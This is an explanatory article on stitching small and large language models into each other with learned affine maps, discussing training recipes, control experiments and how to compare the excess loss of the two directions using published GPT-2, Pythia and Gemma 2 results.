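# The asymmetry between stitching small language models into large ones and the reverse

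## What it means to stitch one language model into another

Model stitching compares two trained neural networks by joining them. A researcher runs an input through the first layers of one network, converts the resulting internal state with a small learned map, and passes it to the later layers of the other network, which finish the computation. If the joined network still performs well, the later layers of the second network can use the output of the first network's early layers, at least after conversion. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and later applied it to language models, which often come in families of several sizes. A small and a large model can be joined in either direction, small into large or large into small, and the results differ.

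### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The language models discussed here are transformers, which predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. GPT-2, the family of models that OpenAI released in 2019 and the running example here, has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding table turns each input token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward module, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output table turns the final vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 reuses its embedding table as the output table.

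Each layer of a language model computes an update and adds it to the vector that reaches it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Its number of dimensions, the model's width, is the same at every layer (768 in GPT-2 small, 1,024 in GPT-2 medium). Later layers receive nothing from earlier ones except the residual stream, so the vectors at any one depth (the activations, one per token) contain everything that the rest of the computation depends on. This makes stitching possible, because the later layers can run on suitable vectors supplied at that depth without the layers that normally produce them.

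Performance needs a unit. For each position, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next; the loss there is −ln p. The average over a text of N tokens is the next-token cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | earlier tokens),

and because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats and a probability of one in twenty costs 3.0. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's whole vocabulary would score 10.8. Differences in loss correspond to ratios of probability: a loss that is 0.3 nats higher means that the correct token got, on (geometric) average, about 1.35 times less probability. The loss of an unmodified model on a given text is its native loss, and within a family the larger model normally has the lower one.

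### One pair of models, two stitches

Here A is the small model and B the large one, with widths d_A and d_B. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) worked with several such pairs in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. In one pair, A is GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and B is GPT-2 medium, which has 24. The researchers cut A just before layer 6 and B just before layer 10, and took the activations there. Layers are counted from zero, so six layers of A and ten layers of B have run before the cut.

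The vectors on the two sides of the cut do not fit each other. One has 768 entries and the other 1,024. Even with equal widths they would not fit, because nothing in training makes the fortieth entry in one model stand for the same thing as the fortieth entry in another. The stitch is the converter. It is an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant offset:

up, from A to B: h_A ↦ h_A P↑ + b↑

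down, from B to A: h_B ↦ h_B P↓ + b↓

The activations h_A and h_B are written as rows, so the matrix goes on the right. The source is the model that supplies the early layers, and the host is the model that supplies the later ones. In an up-stitch, the small model is the source and the large model is the host, while a down-stitch reverses these roles.

| | Up-stitch | Down-stitch |
|---|---|---|
| Source, layers that run | GPT-2 small, 0 to 5 | GPT-2 medium, 0 to 9 |
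| Matrix | P↑, 768 × 1,024 | P↓, 1,024 × 768 |
| Offset | b↑, 1,024 numbers | b↓, 768 numbers |
| Host, layers that run | GPT-2 medium, 10 to 23 | GPT-2 small, 6 to 11 |

In the up-stitch, the first six layers of GPT-2 small turn a ten-token sentence into ten vectors of 768 numbers. The stitch converts each vector separately, with the same matrix and offset, into a vector of 1,024 numbers. GPT-2 medium then runs from layer 10 as though its own first ten layers had produced these vectors, and its output table gives the predictions. In the down-stitch, the first ten layers of GPT-2 medium run, P↓ and b↓ convert each vector to 768 numbers, and the last six layers and output table of GPT-2 small produce the predictions. The two models share a vocabulary, so their tokens and vectors correspond one to one.

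The weights of both models stay frozen, and only the map between them is trained. The map has about 787,000 parameters in either direction, compared with some 124 million in GPT-2 small. It can rotate, stretch, mix and discard directions, but it cannot move information between tokens or compute anything non-linear, such as whether two properties hold at once. A more powerful map could learn part of the task itself, and a good score would then be weak evidence about the two models. Affine maps are now the usual choice, and *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) describes a general consensus that they are suitable.

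The natural score is the excess loss, which is the loss of the stitched pair minus the native loss of the host. An excess of zero means the host does as well on the converted vectors as on its own. The excess can be negative if the source supplies better vectors than the host's own early layers would have.

### Stitching began with image networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the stitching layer, a learned map that joins part of one network to part of another, to test whether image classifiers with different weights capture the same visual information. Their host network was AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They replaced its first layers with those of three similar networks, one trained on the same ImageNet photographs, one on photographs of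 places, and one on a mixture. AlexNet on its own gets 43% of the validation images wrong. With the join after the first convolutional layer, all three hybrids also got 43% wrong. With the join after the fifth, the error was 50% for the ImageNet source, 52% for the mixed one and 65% for the places one. Without a learned map it was over 99%. So the map is necessary, and early layers are more interchangeable than late ones, which depend more on what the network was trained to do. AlexNet was the host in every hybrid, though, so the experiment does not compare the two directions of stitching.

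Seven years later Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, gave the construction a formal definition. Write R for the source network up to the cut, T for the host network from the cut onwards, and S for the stitch. The stitched network is then

F(x) = T(S(R(x))),

and the language-model stitches above have exactly this form. They joined image classifiers that had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. A single affine layer was often enough to bring the pair close to the host's own accuracy, and their worst case on ResNet-20, a small standard classifier, still kept 80% of it. Pairs of wider networks joined better than pairs of narrow ones. They also separated two ways of finding S, matching the activations directly or training on the final task, and the choice matters a good deal for any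 comparison of directions. But direction itself was not at stake in their experiments. Swapping source and host would only have exchanged one random seed for another.

It became a result in its own right with Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, work done at the same time and independently. They defined a stitching penalty: the lowest loss that any stitch from a chosen simple family can reach, minus the host's native loss. This is the excess loss again, under the ideal assumption that training finds the best possible map. A penalty of zero or less means that the source's layers are at least as good for the host as the host's own. (The published text has "non-negative" at this point, which must be a slip, since a positive penalty means that the hybrid is worse.)

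Before relying on the penalty, they checked that the stitch was not doing the learning. They put a network with random weights underneath a trained host. The penalty was high, especially at late cuts, but low at early ones, so a small penalty near the bottom of a network is weak evidence that the source has learnt anything. They also tried the looser alternative of retraining all of the host's upper layers, but that could fail to distinguish a trained source from a random one.

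They then tested whether a better source improves a weaker host, using versions of ResNet-18, another standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In the data experiment, the host was trained on 10,000 pictures and the sources on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000. The source trained on 25,000 pictures made the hybrid better than the host alone, without retraining either part. The source trained on 5,000 made it worse, mostly at cuts in the middle of the network. At the first few layers, all the sources did about equally well. Training length had a similar effect when the host was trained for 80 passes through the data and the sources for 40, 80 and 160. They also trained networks at a quarter of the standard width, at the standard width and at twice that width. The wider sources improved thinner hosts, "but not vice versa".

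The direction of a stitch can carry information that the usual similarity indices cannot show. Centred kernel alignment, which Bansal and colleagues used for comparison, gives a single number for a pair of networks, and the number is the same whichever network comes first. It can show that a thin and a wide network represent data very differently, but not that one would be useful to the other.

The width result alone explains little, because a wider network has more dimensions and is also a better classifier. The experiments on data and training time separate these two factors. Their source and host had the same architecture and number of dimensions, yet a better source still helped and a poorer one did harm. The two directions of stitching can therefore give different results without a difference in width. These experiments cannot show whether a difference in width is an important cause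 in language models, because they all used images. Bansal and colleagues named language as the obvious next test.

A later result suggests that a low penalty may not mean two models represent text alike. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, extended the method to layers of different shapes and found that hybrids of small ResNets could be highly accurate even when the source layer came much later in its network than the host layer did in its own. Layers so far apart should not hold the same information. The researchers suspected that the stitch had found vectors that differ from those the host normally receives but happen to lead to similar answers. If they are right, a good score shows only that the host can run on the converted vectors.

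### Language models, and the difference between the directions

Dar, Geva and colleagues made an early attempt to stitch language models in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022). It was a down-stitch from GPT-2 medium into GPT-2 base, the 12-layer model that others call small. (They label the large model A, the reverse of the convention here.) They did not train the map, reasoning that two models with the same vocabulary share the tokens as a common reference. They multiplied an activation from GPT-2 medium by that model's embedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, then multiplied the scores by the pseudoinverse of GPT-2 base's embedding matrix to get a 768-dimensional activation. The two steps combine into a single 1,024 × 768 matrix.

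The host was only the last three layers of GPT-2 base, fine-tuned to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Of 11 random seeds, 3 gave a hybrid with about 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and only when the activations came from the top layers of GPT-2 medium. It is striking that a map built without any training works at all. But most seeds failed, and the experiment measured sentiment accuracy rather than next-token loss and had no up-stitch for comparison, so it leaves the size of any asymmetry open.

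Chen and colleagues trained affine maps in both directions and scored them by next-token loss. For the GPT-2 pair, the up-stitch (small into medium) reached 3.08 nats and the down-stitch (medium into small) 3.35, compared with 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone and 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone. The up-stitch does almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small, so fourteen layers of GPT-2 medium add almost nothing. The down-stitch does worse than either model alone, although its input comes from the better one. Given the image results, one might have hoped that a small host would improve when a larger model supplies its input.

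There are three candidate explanations for why the two directions recover different amounts of loss, and more than one may be true.

Width may be the cause, because activations passed between the models in either direction have to go through the small model's 768 dimensions, while GPT-2 medium has 1,024.

The small model's activations may not supply information that the large model's later layers need. The small model's early layers may never have computed it, or the activations may hold it in a form that is not linearly readable. In either case, an affine map alone cannot recover it.

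The problem may instead lie in the host, whose later layers learnt to work with one kind of input and may be unable to use the information in another model's activations.

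## Training the two maps so that the directions are comparable

The losses for the two directions have to be comparable before anyone can choose among these explanations. If a training choice suits one direction better, it produces a difference in loss that has nothing to do with the models. Chen and colleagues' recipe is a good one to work through because it is simple and they describe it in detail. They designed it to transfer sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite an activation vector as a few active features from a long learned list) from a small model to a large one, so some of its choices are awkward for comparing directions.

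### Models and text

Chen and colleagues stitched pairs from three families: Pythia with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. The two models in each family were trained on the same data and share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the tokenizers differed, a researcher would need a rule for pairing the models' vectors, such as keeping the last token of each word, and that rule could discard more vectors from one model than from the other. Shared training data also matter, because a model trained on text closer to the test text would have an advantage unrelated to its size.

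The maps were fitted to activations collected at the two cuts while both models processed 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. Each sample was 512 tokens long, which gives about 92 million pairs of vectors. For Gemma, the samples were shortened to 128 tokens to save computing power. Models predict worse with less preceding text, so the Gemma losses can't be compared directly with the others.

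They then scored the stitches on the next 1,000 samples. The maps had not been trained on these, but some of them may well have been in the language models' training data. A larger model tends to memorise more of its training text, which would lower its native loss on those samples and exaggerate its lead over the small model. Testing on text written after both models finished training avoids the problem. It also helps to split the text by document, so that no web page ends up in both the training and test sets, and to set aside a third portion for choosing layers and settings.

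Chen and colleagues masked all special tokens, such as the end-of-document marker, during training. That leaves open what the host should receive at those positions during scoring. Its attention modules still attend to them, and a map that never trained on such vectors can only extrapolate, possibly worse in one direction than in the other. Where the same marker opens every text, the host can keep its own activation there. Nothing precedes the marker, so that activation is always the same and carries no information about the text. Chen and colleagues also found that steering vectors (directions added to the activations to change a model's behaviour) for following instructions transferred poorly between the chat versions of the Gemma models. They suspect the cause is the chat markers, which do not occur in OpenWebText.

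### Where to cut

Neither model has an obvious layer at which to stitch, and the loss depends on which pair of layers is connected. Chen and colleagues picked a layer in the small model arbitrarily, then used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) to find the layer in the large model that matched it best. SVCCA takes the activations of both models on the same small sample of tokens and discards the directions along which they hardly vary. It then finds one direction in each model such that the projections onto them correlate as strongly as possible, then a further pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations, and a score of 1 means that each set of activations, after the trimming, is a linear function of the other. SVCCA takes little compute, and it measures something close to what an affine stitch requires.

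The search varied the large model's layer and kept the small model's fixed. It matched layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small to layer 10 of 24 in GPT-2 medium, and layer 3 of 6 in the smaller Pythia to layer 4 of 12 in the larger one. The large model's cut is relatively early in both families, so it keeps more than half of its layers as a host and runs fewer than half of them as a source. It is hard to say in advance whether this helps the up-stitch or hurts the down-stitch, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on one pair.

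It takes little work to repeat the search from the other side by computing SVCCA between layer 10 of GPT-2 medium and every layer of GPT-2 small. If layer 6 scores highest, the two layers are each other's best partners. If layer 5 or 7 scores higher, it makes sense to train both maps for that pair as well.

SVCCA gives the same number whichever model is the source, so even a two-sided search finds only a good common pair. The best pair for the up-stitch may not be the best for the down-stitch. A researcher can check by training both maps on a grid of pairs around the SVCCA optimum and choosing each direction's best pair on validation text. Both directions need the same number of candidates, because the lowest of thirty noisy losses will usually be lower than the lowest of ten. The losses at the common pair are worth reporting alongside those at each direction's own best pair.

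The choice of layer may not need to be exact in practice. *VERS* (2026) transferred a steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, and a small sweep over the larger model found that layers 22 to 30 behaved alike while layer 18 was too weak. This may not hold for stitching, because a steering vector is a single direction and a stitch has to carry everything the host model needs.

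*KLAS* (2026) chooses where to cut with a criterion other than SVCCA. It trains linear probes to predict a next-token distribution from every layer and cuts where the distributions match best. On TruthfulQA, a question-answering test, this slightly beat a rule based on layer counts for Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters (0.593 against 0.576 in word overlap with the reference answers for the smaller hybrids). All the hybrids ran from the small model into the large one, so the results don't show whether the same cuts suit a down-stitch.

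### The objective and its four terms

Chen and colleagues trained both maps at once. Write T↑ for the whole up map, matrix and offset, and T↓ for the down map. For each token they minimised

L = MSE(T↑(h_A), h_B) + MSE(T↓(h_B), h_A) + α MSE(T↓(T↑(h_A)), h_A) + α MSE(T↑(T↓(h_B)), h_B),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the entries of two vectors. The first two terms are reconstruction errors: each map should turn the source's activation into the one the host would have computed for the same token. The terms with α are inversion penalties on the two round trips. An activation that goes from A to B and back to A should return unchanged, and so should one that goes from B to A and back.

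The penalties are meant for transferring sparse autoencoders, which involves mapping an activation of B down, running it through the autoencoder, and mapping the result back up. They complicate the comparison of directions because they tie the two maps together. They are also unequal. A 768-dimensional vector can be mapped into 1,024 dimensions and back without loss, but a 1,024-dimensional vector generally cannot be recovered after being mapped into 768, so the penalty on the round trip from B never reaches zero. The down map is therefore trained partly to preserve as much of B's activation as possible, whether or not that helps it imitate A's.

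To choose α, Chen and colleagues tried several values and recorded the next-token loss of both stitches and both round trips, along with the damage done by an autoencoder transferred from A to B. They report that the penalty improved fidelity, and they used α = 1.0 in all experiments because they judged it a good balance. Since they chose this value to balance five measurements, it may not be the best for either stitch alone. Someone measuring the asymmetry should therefore look at the two stitch losses separately at several values of α, including 0.

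At α = 0 the objective splits into two ordinary regressions, each with an exact solution. If C_AB is the matrix of covariances between the entries of h_A and h_B, C_AA and C_BB are the covariances within each model, and μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations, then

P↑ = C_AA⁻¹ C_AB, b↑ = μ_B − μ_A P↑

P↓ = C_BB⁻¹ C_BA, b↓ = μ_A − μ_B P↓

These maps are not inverses of each other, because regression shrinks whatever it cannot predict well. Along a pair of directions with correlation ρ (the quantity that SVCCA averages), each map multiplies the activation by ρ in standardised units, so a round trip multiplies it by ρ². At ρ = 0.7, a round trip keeps about half of the activation. The inversion penalty can counteract this shrinkage only by moving the maps away from the best one-way predictions.

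Chen and colleagues trained on raw activations, which can differ greatly in size between two models. Once the penalties couple the maps, the fit favours the terms of the model with the larger activations. Dividing each term by the variance of its target removes this bias. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) similarly divides by the size of the target activation in its objective, to make layers at different depths comparable. *VERS* fitted its maps by ridge regression, which penalises large matrix entries, so the same penalty strength shrinks the two maps by different amounts if the sources differ in scale.

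### Equal fitting budgets

Chen and colleagues started the offsets at zero and trained with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.0001 that decayed along a cosine curve. They clipped the gradient norm at 1.0 and made two passes through the data. They found that the schedule made little difference and thought one pass would probably have been enough.

Training both maps for the same number of steps does not guarantee that they fit equally well. In the GPT-2 pair, each output of the up map is a regression on 768 inputs, and each output of the down map is a regression on 1,024. With 92 million vectors the difference hardly matters. With a few thousand, the down map would overfit more and do worse on new text for that reason alone. Gradient descent is also slow along directions in which the source varies little, and the two models may differ in how many such directions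 they have. The exact solution at α = 0 is a useful check. If Adam's reconstruction error on held-out text is close to that of the exact solution for both maps, the optimiser is not the cause of the asymmetry.

Tuning is also part of the budget. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) lists separate settings for every combination of source and target model. This is sensible, and it is fair if both directions get the same number of tuning trials.

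### Reconstruction error or the host's loss

The maps described so far are trained to minimize reconstruction error but scored on next-token loss. Chen and colleagues could have trained them on next-token loss directly, by sending the gradient back through the frozen later layers of the host. They judged the extra computation unnecessary and found reconstruction error sufficient to align the models.

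Reconstruction training can be sufficient without being the best choice, because reconstruction error weighs each direction of the host's activation by how much it varies, not by how much the later layers depend on it. So a map can reproduce most of an activation but lose a small part that decides the next token, and this loss may not harm the two hosts equally. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore call reconstruction training potentially too "penalizing", and training on the output too "forgiving".

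There is strong evidence, at least for images, that training on the loss is forgiving, in that a hybrid can classify well even when the map produces activations that are abnormal for the host. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity stitched layers of the same network to one another and checked whether each layer came out as most similar to itself, as it should. With maps trained on the classification loss, this happened in only 64% of cases for ResNet-18 and 24% for a small vision transformer. With maps fitted by reconstruction, it happened in 100% of cases for both. They also trained detectors to tell the host's normal activations from abnormal ones. The detectors could usually separate the loss-trained maps' activations from normal ones almost perfectly, although the hybrids classified very well. This was sometimes true even when a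 layer was stitched to itself and training began from the identity map.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu tested whether the source needs to contain the right information at all. They trained one network to recognise background colours in pictures without digits, and stitched it into a network trained on greyscale digits. They trained and tested the map on the colour pictures, with each colour standing for a class. The hybrid reached 100% accuracy, above the digit network's own 99% on digits. They also stitched random vectors, clustered around one centre per class, into a standard ImageNet classifier. When they stitched at the middle of the network or later, the hybrid scored above 96%, compared with 76% for the classifier on real photographs.

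They also found that a source trained on colour improved a host trained on digit shapes, and that at some layers the reverse was true. Beating the host's own score therefore does not show that the source has better representations, because by that test each network would be better than the other.

Training a stitch by reconstruction does not fully prevent misleading results. Athanasiadis and colleagues took a classifier that relied on coloured pixels planted in its training pictures and stitched it into a normal one. At late layers the hybrid agreed closely with the normal classifier under every objective they tried, including reconstruction. Balogh and Jelasity looked for corresponding layers in two vision transformers that differed only in their random seed. Reconstruction-trained stitches found the right layer 12% of the time and loss-trained stitches 10%, while guessing among the 12 layers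 would give 8%. Vision transformers are closer to language models than ResNets are, so the advantage of reconstruction may be smaller in language models than the ResNet results suggest.

There is still a good case for loss training, because the stitching penalty of Bansal and colleagues is defined by the best possible map, and only loss training is designed to find that map. A reconstruction-trained stitch gives an upper bound on the penalty, which could be loose in one direction and tight in the other. The objections to loss training are mainly to treating a low loss as proof that two models represent things alike, whereas the asymmetry concerns how much loss a host can recover.

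The most dramatic failures also depend on a special feature of the task. Smith and colleagues think their stitches worked because the source vectors fell into well-separated clusters, one per class, and accuracy dropped when they added noise around the clusters. Matching ten clusters to ten answers is easy. Next-token prediction has tens of thousands of possible answers and no such clusters, so stitching this way should be much harder. The experiments didn't test this, since all three sets used image models.

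Balogh and Jelasity accept a failed loss-trained stitch as evidence that two representations are not functionally similar, but Smith and colleagues point out that the training may have missed a good map. Starting the training from the exact reconstruction solution reduces that risk, because that map already works reasonably well.

It is sensible to fit each map by exact regression, then continue training it on the host's next-token loss, recording that loss after each stage. If the asymmetry shrinks in the second measurement, part of it came from the reconstruction objective. The retrained map's reconstruction error is also worth recording, since a large rise means that the map now produces activations unlike the ones the host normally receives. Both maps should train on the same number of tokens, not for the same computing time. In the GPT-2 pair, the gradient for the up map passes through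 14 layers of the larger model, while the gradient for the down map passes through only six layers of the smaller one, so equal time would give the down map many more steps.

Loss training can use either the actual next token or the host's own predicted distribution as its target. With the host's prediction as the target, the best possible result is to imitate the host exactly, so a down-stitch gets no credit for improving on its host. The actual next token is the right target for measuring excess loss. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the two targets gave highly correlated results, but Athanasiadis and colleagues found cases where they differ. They also propose an intermediate method, which matches the host's activations at the cut and at every later layer up to the second-to-last. On images, models stitched this way agreed with the host about as well as those trained on the host's predictions,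 and better than those trained by plain reconstruction.

### Control stitches

Raw excess loss combines the effects of imperfect fitting, independent training, and the difference in model size. Separating these effects requires stitches that include only some of them. In the table, A′ and B′ are copies of A and B trained from different random seeds.

| Source | Into host A | Into host B | What contributes to the excess loss |
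|---|---|---|---|
| The host itself | A → A | B → B | Fitting, and anything the map learns by itself |
| Same size, other seed | A′ → A | B′ → B | The above, plus independent training |
| Other size | B → A (down) | A → B (up) | The above, plus the difference in size |

When a model is stitched into itself at the same layer, the best reconstruction map is the identity, which gives an excess loss of zero, so any excess above zero is a fitting failure. Under loss training the excess can fall below zero, because the map is then a small trainable layer that adapts the host to the text. Smith and colleagues saw accuracy rise when they stitched a network to itself. In the GPT-2 pair this layer has about 590,000 parameters in the small model and 1.05 million in the medium one, so the two hosts may not gain equally. It is therefore fairer to compare each loss-trained hybrid with its host's own self-stitch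 than with the unmodified host.

Stitching between seeds helps separate the effect of model size from that of independent training, which the up- and down-stitch alone cannot do. If stitching A′ into A already produces most of the excess loss from stitching B into A, then most of the down-stitch's excess comes from independent training, not size. Subtracting the A′-into-A excess from the B-into-A excess estimates the size effect for host A, and the same subtraction with B′ estimates it for host B. These are only estimates because the subtraction assumes that the two effects add, and several seeds are needed to show how much the results vary.

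*Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, compared nine copies of Pythia-70M with different seeds. A sparse autoencoder from one copy failed on the activations of the others, often doing worse than a constant guess. After a fitted rotation of the activations, it explained between 85% and 99% of their variance. Two seeds may differ mainly by a rotation, which an affine stitch can easily undo. But random noise with the right mean and covariance scored between 94% and 98%, so a high score does not prove that the rotation matched the two copies token by token. The seed control still needs a measurement of next-token loss, which the post did not include.

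Another control tests whether the map is learning the task itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), which defines a stitching error for each direction, suggests measuring this unwanted learning by stitching from a randomly initialised network, as Bansal and colleagues did for images. A language-model pair needs a random network of each width, because a map can fit more from 1,024 random features than from 768, and because even a random transformer passes on information about the current token.

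All of these controls take little compute. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full stitch run on roughly 200 million tokens of saved Pythia activations takes about a sixtieth of the arithmetic needed to train one sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70M.

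## Scoring the two directions

Once both maps are trained, each stitched pair has a loss on the test text. Each loss needs a reference point before the two directions can be compared, because the up-stitch finishes in the better host model and the down-stitch in the worse one. The choice of reference point can decide which direction appears to lose more.

### The one-way losses

Chen and colleagues measured these losses, in nats per token, for their three pairs:

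| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Up-stitch | Down-stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The figures come from the preprint that Chen and colleagues posted in June 2025. They later published the work at NeurIPS as *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), with essentially the same abstract. Anyone who builds on the exact numbers should check them against the conference text.

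Each loss is an average over 1,000 texts, or about 512,000 tokens for Pythia and GPT-2 and 128,000 for Gemma, whose texts were shorter. Numbers are comparable only within a row, where all four use the same texts and tokenizer, because a model whose tokenizer splits text into longer pieces makes fewer but harder predictions.

Chen and colleagues give no error bars for these losses. A researcher who repeats the experiment can get them cheaply by saving the loss of both native models and both stitched pairs on every document, drawing 1,000 documents at random with replacement, recomputing the comparison, and repeating this a few thousand times. All four losses should come from the same draw. A hard document raises all of them, and much of that shared noise cancels in the differences. (This captures the variation between documents only. Variation between training runs of the maps needs several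 runs.)

### Raw loss and excess loss

Raw loss is the stitched pair's loss with nothing subtracted. The up-stitch is better by 0.22 nats for Pythia and 0.27 for GPT-2, while the down-stitch is better by 0.55 for Gemma. Raw loss is the right measure for someone who wants to run a hybrid and cares only about how well it predicts text, though that person would not want any of these six, since the small model alone predicts at least as well and takes less compute to run. Raw loss is flawed as a comparison of representations because the up-stitch has the stronger host, and a good score may come more from that host than from the activations it received.

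Excess loss is the stitched model's loss minus the host's native loss. In the GPT-2 pair, it is 3.08 − 2.77 = 0.31 nats for the up-stitch and 3.35 − 3.07 = 0.28 for the down-stitch. Across the three pairs, it is 0.85, 0.31 and 0.92 nats for the up-stitch and 0.61, 0.28 and 0.21 for the down-stitch. The up-stitch has the higher excess loss in every pair, including the two where its raw loss was lower.

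This measure shows how much worse a host does on converted activations than on its own, and it is an upper bound on the stitching penalty of Bansal and colleagues. The Gemma up-stitch gives the correct token about 2.5 times less probability than the 9B model alone does, and the Gemma down-stitch gives it about 1.2 times less than the 2B model alone does. Chen and colleagues describe stitched performance in general as "close to ground truth", which is fair for the down-stitch but generous for the up-stitch.

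The GPT-2 result is close to a tie. Its two excess losses differ by 0.03 nats, but that figure is calculated from four published numbers that may each be off by 0.005 because of rounding. The true difference could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05 nats, and the choice of texts adds further uncertainty.

### Subtracting the native gap

Excess loss is arguably unfair to the up-stitch, because the small model may never have computed some of the information the large model needs. In that case, even an ideal conversion could not bring the hybrid's loss down to the large model's native loss.

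A simple correction subtracts the native gap (the small model's native loss minus the large model's) from the up-stitch's excess. The gap is 0.46 nats for Pythia, 0.30 for GPT-2 and 0.16 for Gemma, so the up-stitch's adjusted excess is 0.39, 0.01 and 0.76, respectively. The down-stitch's host is the small model, so its excess stays at 0.61, 0.28 and 0.21. On this measure, the down-stitch has the larger excess for Pythia and GPT-2, and the up-stitch has the larger excess for Gemma.

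The algebra behind the reversal is short. With L_A and L_B for the native losses and L↑ and L↓ for the stitched ones,

adjusted up excess = (L↑ − L_B) − (L_A − L_B) = L↑ − L_A

down excess = L↓ − L_A

Both are distances from the small model's native loss. The adjusted measure therefore always ranks the two directions as raw loss does, and it differs from raw loss only in having a meaningful zero. A value of 0.01 for the GPT-2 up-stitch means that the hybrid predicts almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small. The relation to plain excess loss is equally simple:

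(up excess − down excess) = (L↑ − L↓) + native gap

Plain excess loss therefore reverses the raw ranking whenever the up-stitch has the lower raw loss, but by less than the native gap. This happens for Pythia, where the raw losses differ by 0.22 and the native gap is 0.46, and narrowly for GPT-2, where the figures are 0.27 and 0.30.

How much of the gap should one subtract? Taking off all of it amounts to assuming that the large model's advantage comes entirely from its early layers, which the up-stitch leaves out. Part of the advantage may instead lie in the later layers, which the up-stitch keeps. Suppose that a share s of the gap comes from the early layers and that the two parts simply add, which is a simplification. Then the up-stitch's unavoidable handicap is s times the gap, and the two directions tie at

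s = (up excess − down excess) / native gap.

The formula gives a threshold of 0.52 for Pythia and 0.10 for GPT-2. The down-stitch loses more if the early layers account for more than about half of Pythia's gap, or more than about a tenth of GPT-2's. For Gemma the threshold is 4.4, and since a share cannot exceed 1, the up-stitch loses more however the gap is split.

The same reasoning applies to the down-stitch, which gets the better early layers and could therefore beat its host by s times the gap. Holding the down-stitch to that higher standard halves the break-even shares, to 0.26 for Pythia, 0.05 for GPT-2 and 2.2 for Gemma. Researchers cannot determine s from the six losses, so anyone who reports a gap-adjusted asymmetry is making an assumption about s and should state it.

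### Loss recovered

The measures so far compare a stitched pair with a good model. One can also ask how far it is from a host that knows nothing about the text, and this is common practice in research on sparse autoencoders. The measure is

loss recovered = (L_floor − L_stitched) / (L_floor − L_host),

where L_host is the host's native loss and L_floor is its loss when its input at the cut carries no information. A score of 1 means that the host does as well as on its own activations, and a score of 0 means that the stitch is useless to it.

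The floor usually comes from mean ablation. The researcher replaces the host's activation at the cut with its average over a large sample of text, using the same vector at every token position, and runs the remaining layers. A least-squares map whose matrix is fixed at zero outputs this same average, so mean ablation is the best reconstruction, in squared error, that a stitch can make without using its source. Loss recovered therefore measures how much the host gains from the map's use of the source.

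The loss under mean ablation also has a useful lower limit. If every position holds the same vector, each attention module averages identical vectors and returns the same result everywhere, so the host makes one fixed prediction for the whole text. The best fixed prediction matches the token frequencies in that text, and its loss is the entropy of those frequencies. A mean-ablation floor far above that entropy suggests that the mean vector has disrupted the host's later layers. This inflates the score, because the same excess loss looks smaller against a higher floor. Replacing the activations with zeros risks more disruption, since a zero vector may be further from anything the host normally receives.

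Chen and colleagues did not publish mean-ablation floors for these stitches, so the arithmetic below uses an **invented** floor of 7.5 nats for every host. For the GPT-2 up-stitch, the result is (7.5 − 3.08) / (7.5 − 2.77) = 4.42 / 4.73, or 93.4%. The table compares it with the other measures. Lower is better in every row except the last.

| Measure | Pythia up | Pythia down | GPT-2 up | GPT-2 down | Gemma up | Gemma down |
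|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.28 | 2.73 |
| Excess loss | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Excess, native gap subtracted from up | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Loss recovered, invented floor of 7.5 | 80.5% | 84.4% | 93.4% | 93.7% | 82.1% | 95.8% |

With this floor, the up-stitch recovers less in every pair, as it does by excess loss. That ranking can change if the two hosts have different floors, as they would in a real experiment. If the small model's floor stays at 7.5 and only the large model's rises, the GPT-2 directions tie when the large model's floor reaches about 7.67, less than a fifth of a nat higher. The Pythia directions tie at about 8.57. For Gemma, the large model's floor would have to be above 24 nats, more than twice the loss of uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary, so a plausible floor would not change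 the ranking.

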